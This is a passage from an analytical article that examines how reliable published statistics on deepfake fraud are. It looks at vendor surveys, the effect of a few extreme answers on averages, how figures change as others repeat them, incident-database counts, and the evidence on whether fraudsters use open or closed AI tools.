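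Even so, Pindrop's results are hard to reconcile with the FBI's. If one in four of the 74% had an incident costing $1 million or more, then 185 of every 1,000 companies this size had one, at a combined cost of at least $185 million. The US has several thousand such companies. Yet all the businesses that reported AI-related email compromise to the FBI in 2025 lost a total of $30 million. Companies may not report being deceived, the two sources cover different periods, and some deepfake attacks belong in other FBI categories. But the survey probably also overstates the problem, because companies with a fraud problem are more likely to respond.

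### How one answer can change an average

Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley explained in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) why surveys are especially bad at measuring losses from cybercrime. Most respondents lose nothing and a few lose a great deal, so the average depends almost entirely on those few answers, which the pollster usually cannot check.

If one of 250 survey respondents reports a loss of $50 million, that answer alone raises the average by $200,000, whether it is true, exaggerated or a typing error. Scaling up to a whole country magnifies the effect. In one of Florêncio and Herley's examples, a single person in a survey of 1,000 who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million.

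Errors in a survey of losses mostly cannot offset each other the way they tend to in an election poll. A respondent who lost nothing can wrongly report $1 million, but nobody can report a loss below zero to balance it. A survey can also underestimate losses if it happens to miss the few companies with enormous ones.

Regula's average could have this problem. With 575 respondents, one company that had lost $25 million, as in the Hong Kong case, would add about $43,000 to the average, or nearly a tenth of the $450,000. Two or three such answers could account for a quarter of it, but they would hardly change the median, the amount that half the companies exceeded.

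Pindrop's cost figures are less affected by extreme answers because they give the share of companies above a threshold. One extreme answer among 185 changes that share by only about half a percentage point. However, this method does not correct for respondents who mistake an ordinary fraud for a deepfake or guess at the cost.

### Managers' estimates of AI's share

Signicat, a Norwegian identity verification company, published the widely quoted figure that 42.5% of fraud attempts in the financial sector are "AI-driven". The figure comes from *The Battle Against AI-Driven Identity Fraud* (2024), a survey of more than 1,200 fraud decision-makers at European banks, insurers and payment companies. It averages what managers believed, although the decimal point makes it look like a measurement.

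In Pindrop's call data, by contrast, synthetic and replayed voices made up 0.90% of confirmed fraud in 2024. That figure covers only voices on the phone, whereas managers could also count a phishing email written by a chatbot or a forged document as AI-driven. Both figures could be roughly right if criminals use AI mostly for text and documents, but then the 42.5% would be a poor measure of deepfake fraud. Fraud teams also often can't tell whether a criminal used AI to write a message, so many of the answers must have been guesses.

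### Pindrop's exposure estimates

Exposure, the money a vendor considers at risk, is an even less direct measure of money lost. Pindrop put the fraud exposure of call centres at $5 billion in its 2024 report and at $44.5 billion in its 2025 report, nearly nine times as much.

More frequent fraud can explain only a little of this. The 26% rise in fraud per call that Pindrop reported for 2024 would have raised $5 billion to about $6.3 billion. The remaining sevenfold increase must come from other changes, such as more calls, a higher assumed value per account at risk or a wider definition of exposure. Call volume to US businesses is unlikely to have grown nearly that much in a year, so most of the jump probably reflects a change in method or assumptions.

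Pindrop's $44.5 billion estimate for 2025 is also more than twice the losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI that year. This is possible because exposure can far exceed losses and banks do not report every fraud to the FBI. But the gap makes the estimate a poor guide to losses from deepfakes, particularly since machine-made voices make up such a small part of confirmed phone fraud.

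## Disputes over vendor incentives and over open and closed tools

Most critics of vendor statistics argue that published figures tend to make fraud look like a bigger problem than it is, even if nobody lies. Their reasoning is that a vendor sells more when its customers worry about fraud, and it chooses which of its numbers to put in the headline. Outsiders can't check that choice because the underlying calls and identity checks are private.

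Security vendors have a commercial interest in high fraud figures, though that does not mean any particular figure is too high. *Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B* (Singal, 2026) reports a $25 million investment in the voice company Modulate and a forecast that checks will approach 5.5 billion a year by 2028.

In the notes to *Separating fact from fiction in Deepfakes*, the host of the podcast Crucial Tech writes that a pitch about a partnership between two vendors, Reality Defender and ValidSoft, "threw out a few statistics that seemed a bit off" and that research showed how far off they were. Some people in the security industry are also cautious about such figures. Bogdan Botezatu, of the antivirus company Bitdefender, told StarTalk that it is "very hard to put numbers" on scams worldwide. Khalil (2025) warns in *Deepfake Statistics 2026*, a page published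 by a security firm, that counts of files, attacks, victims and losses "are not interchangeable".

The best-known precedent is a 2009 claim by McAfee, another antivirus company, that cybercrime cost companies worldwide more than $1 trillion a year. President Obama repeated the figure that May. In 2012 ProPublica traced it to a survey in which companies had estimated combined losses of $4.6 billion. McAfee had scaled this up to the whole world for a press release, though the survey answers could not support that extrapolation, and the $1 trillion figure did not appear in the study itself. Eugene Spafford, a Purdue University researcher who had worked on the survey data, told ProPublica that the number appalled him. A 2013 study that McAfee paid for gave a range of $300 billion to $1 trillion, with the old figure as the upper limit.

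### Which figure goes in the headline

Pindrop was clearly selective in the figures it presented in its 2025 report, and readers can check this against the yearly rates it also printed. The figures cover all phone fraud, not only deepfakes.

| Industry | Change in fraud rate, 2023 to 2024 | Rise that Pindrop highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | +8% | +61% since 2020 |
| Credit unions | −15% | +38% since 2020 |
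| Insurers | +19% | +19% in a year |
| Brokerages | −26% | +209% since 2020 |
| Retailers | +107% | +107% in a year |

The comparison year changes from row to row, and the highlighted figure is always an increase. Fraud at credit unions and brokerages fell in the latest year. Pindrop reports both declines in the text, but someone skimming the headings would see only increases.

Figures from Yoti, a British company that checks people's ages and identities, show how much the choice of statistic can matter. According to Biometric Update's *Putting numbers and weighing answers to the deepfake fraud dilemma*, deepfakes and injection attacks rose from 1.6% of Yoti's checks in 2023 to 3.9%, an increase of about 144%. Yoti also saw attacks rise from 1,000 a day in February 2024 to more than 6,000 a day in January 2025, an increase of 500%. The two increases cover different periods and, apparently,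 different sets of checks. Yoti performs 5 million checks a week, or about 714,000 a day, and 6,000 is 0.8% of that. If both figures count the same attacks, the 3.9% can apply to only about a fifth of Yoti's checks.

Vendors can reply that nobody else can count deepfake fraud attempts. When software blocks an attempt, there is often no victim to report it, so the vendor may hold the only record. Sumsub's chief executive, Andrew Sever, told PhilSTAR Tech (2026) that "about eight out of 10 crypto exchanges are our customers". If so, Sumsub sees far more of this fraud than any police force. Because many victims never report, the true amount may also exceed every published count. The lack of an outside count is a good reason to use vendors' data, but it also makes independent checks more important, because there is nothing to compare the data against to expose a mistake.

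Commercial interest does not push every number up. Pindrop forecast that phone fraud would rise 4% in 2024, then measured a 26% rise. Vendors also have to convince buyers that their products work. *Identity in the Age of Deepfakes* (Koch, 2025), written by a director at Entrust, says deepfakes will not bring a "fraud apocalypse" because trained software can find traces that people miss. The same article repeats Onfido's figure of a 3,000% rise in deepfake attempts. A vendor can consistently claim both that attacks are rising sharply and that its products work if it reports many attempts and few successes, but vendors know least about the successes.

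Critics can use vendors' own documents to show that headlines are selective, but proving that a vendor falsified data would require evidence such as an audit, employee testimony or raw records that contradict the published counts. The critics named here offer none of these. Inconsistent figures are not proof either, since some make the problem look smaller. For example, Resemble AI, which sells both voice cloning and deepfake detection, put documented losses from deepfake fraud in 2025 at $1.28 billion, but its breakdown of $1.34 billion for consumers and $74.9 million for companies adds up to about $1.41 billion. A greater weakness is that a single $700 million case makes up about half of that sum.

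### How figures change as others repeat them

Deloitte says that deepfake incidents in financial technology rose 700% in 2023, citing a *Wall Street Journal* article. The figure probably came from a single vendor, Sumsub, which Deloitte does not mention, so readers see only a consultancy and a newspaper as its sources.

Pindrop fairly summarizes Deloitte's forecast that generative AI could help push US fraud losses to $40 billion. Harvey Nash's *Deepfakes, Fraud, and the AI Arms Race*, which introduces an interview with the head of Reality Defender, changes this to "deepfake-related losses projected to hit $40 billion", but Deloitte's total also includes internet crime that doesn't involve AI.

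Pindrop also credits a survey by Medius, a maker of accounting software, with finding that 92% of businesses had lost money to deepfakes and that the average loss was nearly $450,000. The average matches the one in Regula's 2024 survey, and the 92% probably comes from there too. Pindrop's footnote is misnumbered and leads to a Zoom blog post about hybrid work. The 92% more likely describes companies that had already encountered a deepfake than all businesses. About half of Regula's respondents had encountered audio deepfakes and about half video ones, so 92% of all respondents could have lost money to these only if hardly any had encountered both.

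Pindrop makes a larger error on a web page that advertises its 2025 report. It says call centres lost an estimated $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, "driven by AI threats", and cites the report as its source. In the report, Pindrop credits the $12.5 billion to the FTC, whose figure covers all the fraud losses that consumers reported that year, including losses to scams by email, text message and social media that never involved a call centre. The "2.6M fraud events" on the same page match the number of fraud reports that the FTC received in 2024.

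Estimates are also sometimes reported as measurements. Signicat's 42.5% figure came from a survey of managers, but FF News describes it as a share of fraud attempts "detected". Pindrop quotes the figure twice, once to introduce its own deepfake forecast.

When five sources copy a figure from one vendor, any mistake in the vendor's count appears in all five. Their agreement doesn't corroborate the figure, which would require a second count that could have come out differently, but readers may still take them for five pieces of evidence.

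### A count from outside the industry

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, comes closest to such a count. In *AI Incident Roundup*, its editor, Atherton (2026), described impersonation for profit as the largest thread among 108 entries added between November 2025 and January 2026. Most of these scams used a fake endorsement from a politician or celebrity to sell an investment. According to Voice&Data, the news site Cybernews sorted the database's 346 incidents for 2025 and found 132 cases of fraud, 107 of which involved deepfakes. This is good evidence, independent of vendors' detection software, that deepfake fraud occurs in many countries.

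The database is much weaker evidence of how common the fraud is. Vendors mostly count failed attempts on businesses, whereas the database depends on journalists, who mostly cover scams that worked. The FBI received about 170 complaints mentioning AI in 2025 for every fraud case in the database. The entries also vary in size. One covers 5,000 Swedish investors who lost 500 million kronor, and another covers a man in India who lost about $2,000.

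Changes over time depend partly on what editors and reporters look for. In August 2026, Atherton listed 27 scams among 148 new entries, or 18%, while fraud made up 38% of Cybernews's count for 2025. This does not mean that fraud's share of AI harm halved, because Atherton had deliberately searched older coverage from Kosovo, which added many political fakes. Atherton also warns against reading the groupings as measures of frequency. OECD (2025), which runs a separate monitor of AI incidents in the news, notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but shrinking as a share of all AI news. A rising count may therefore partly reflect more reporting on AI.

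Counts also depend on the rules for including a case. *AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026), an academic study, analysed 167 documented cases from 2019 to 2025, not many more than Cybernews found for 2025 alone. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, counted 580 deepfake incidents of all kinds in the first half of 2025, but its total is not independent of vendors because it combined the database with Resemble AI's records. Most of the 580 probably came from Resemble AI, since Cybernews found only 179 deepfake cases in the database for the whole year.

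A database entry can also repeat a misleading total from the press. The AI Incident Database's *Unknown voice cloning technology developers* includes a Malaysian case in which deepfakes of politicians promoted investment scams, and it lists 13,956 cases and losses of 2.11 billion ringgit in a year. But Biometric Update reports that Malaysian police had received 454 reports of deepfake fraud, with losses of 2.27 million ringgit, about a thousandth as much. The larger figures probably cover investment scams of every kind.

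*The Guardian* covered the database's February roundup. Within days, *Deepfake Fraud Reaches Industrial Scale* (2026) credited what appears to be the same analysis to Sumsub, a vendor, and described it as "corroborated" by the newspaper.

### Whether fraudsters use open or closed tools

Pindrop is better placed than most to estimate how much fraud involves open tools and how much involves closed ones. By 2024 it was training its detector on more than 500 speech engines, and Pindrop says the system can also identify which AI model produced a voice. It warns that open tools let fraudsters avoid the watermarks and other protections that commercial companies have introduced. Yet its 2025 report does not break down fraud by engine, or even by open versus closed tools.

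Pindrop mostly offers evidence of the supply of tools. It notes that Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, hosted more than 2,400 text-to-speech models in 2024, but many of these may never have been used in fraud. Under a heading about "open-access models", it gives two examples: DeepSeek, which is a text model, and OmniHuman-1, which ByteDance announced without releasing its weights. Pindrop also writes that most fraudsters use "commercial or open-source" models, a category that covers nearly everything available.

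The best-known figures from Sumsub, Entrust, Regula and Deloitte do not separate open from closed tools. Deloitte mentions scamming software sold on the dark web for $20 to thousands of dollars, but does not identify the models it uses. Koch says both open and proprietary models can produce convincing fakes, and shows identity documents made with ChatGPT, a closed tool. This shows what the tools can do, but not how often criminals use each kind. In its 2024 threat report, the vendor iProov named the face-swapping programs it saw most often, one of them open source, but did not give each program's share.

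#### Why tracing a fake is difficult

Source tracing is the attempt to identify which system made a fake by looking for patterns in its audio or image. Phone calls are poor samples because phone networks have traditionally removed the higher frequencies and compressed the rest, which can erase some of those patterns. Software trained on a fixed list of systems may also attribute a voice from a new system to the most similar one on the list.

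*Open-Set Source Tracing of Audio Deepfake Systems* (2025), by Pindrop researchers Nicholas Klein, Hemlata Tak and Elie Khoury, examines how well software can recognize that a deepfake came from an engine it wasn't trained on. When set to accept 95% of samples from engines in its training data, their best version wrongly accepted 8.3% of samples from other engines. This is a promising result on a research dataset, but fraud calls are noisier, and new engines appear constantly.

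Even a correct trace may not show whether the tool was open or closed, because both kinds can share a design. Pindrop recommends identifying the parts of a speech system, such as the acoustic model, which produces a description of the sound, and the vocoder, which turns that description into audio. Its examples include Tacotron and WaveNet, two designs that Google published. Google has used WaveNet in a paid service, and other programmers have written open versions of both designs.

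Criminals also buy tools from intermediaries. Sumsub's executives told PhilSTAR Tech that "fraud-as-a-service" lets criminals share tools and infrastructure across borders. A scammer who rents such a service may not know whether it runs an open model or resells access to a closed one.

#### The evidence on each side

In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, examined voice cloning services from six companies. It found that four of them, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, had no technical way to confirm that the speaker had agreed to the cloning. Users only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration. A closed tool can therefore be nearly as easy to misuse as an open one, although the test did not measure how many criminals exploit this.

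In some cases, investigators do know the tool. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. Pindrop traced the voice to ElevenLabs, which suspended the account, and the man who made the recording confirmed that he had used ElevenLabs. This was election interference rather than financial fraud, but it shows that tracing can work on a real call and that the owner of a closed tool can act afterwards. In a fraud case listed by Atherton, which involved no deepfake, Google alleged that a group had used Gemini, Google's own closed model, to build websites for text-message scams.

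Comparable evidence about open tools is scarcer, but this does not mean that criminals use them less. Only closed tools have an owner who can keep account records and report abuse, so cases with a known tool will tend to over-represent closed tools. In most cases, the tool is unknown. No title among the first 25 scams in Atherton's August list names a generative model, although two name platforms sold to scammers. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* lists the developer as unknown in almost half of all reported AI incidents, not only fraud.

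A vendor's breakdown by tool could also be biased, because detectors more often catch engines they were trained on. Pindrop reports detection rates of 99% for those engines and 90% for others. If fraudsters used open and closed tools equally, and Pindrop had trained on all the open ones and none of the closed ones, about 52% of its detections would come from open tools and 48% from closed ones. That bias is small, so a published breakdown would still be useful if the detection rates held up on real calls.

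Growth in deepfake fraud does not by itself show that the release of open models caused it. Closed services became cheaper and more convincing over the same years, and vendors improved their detectors and gained customers. The weak safeguards at some closed services also do not show that open release made no difference, since open models may have attracted criminals whom even a simple account check would have deterred. To separate these explanations, researchers would need counts of fraud cases by tool from before and after a major open release, using the same detector and the same customers. They would also need to know whether total fraud rose or criminals only switched tools.
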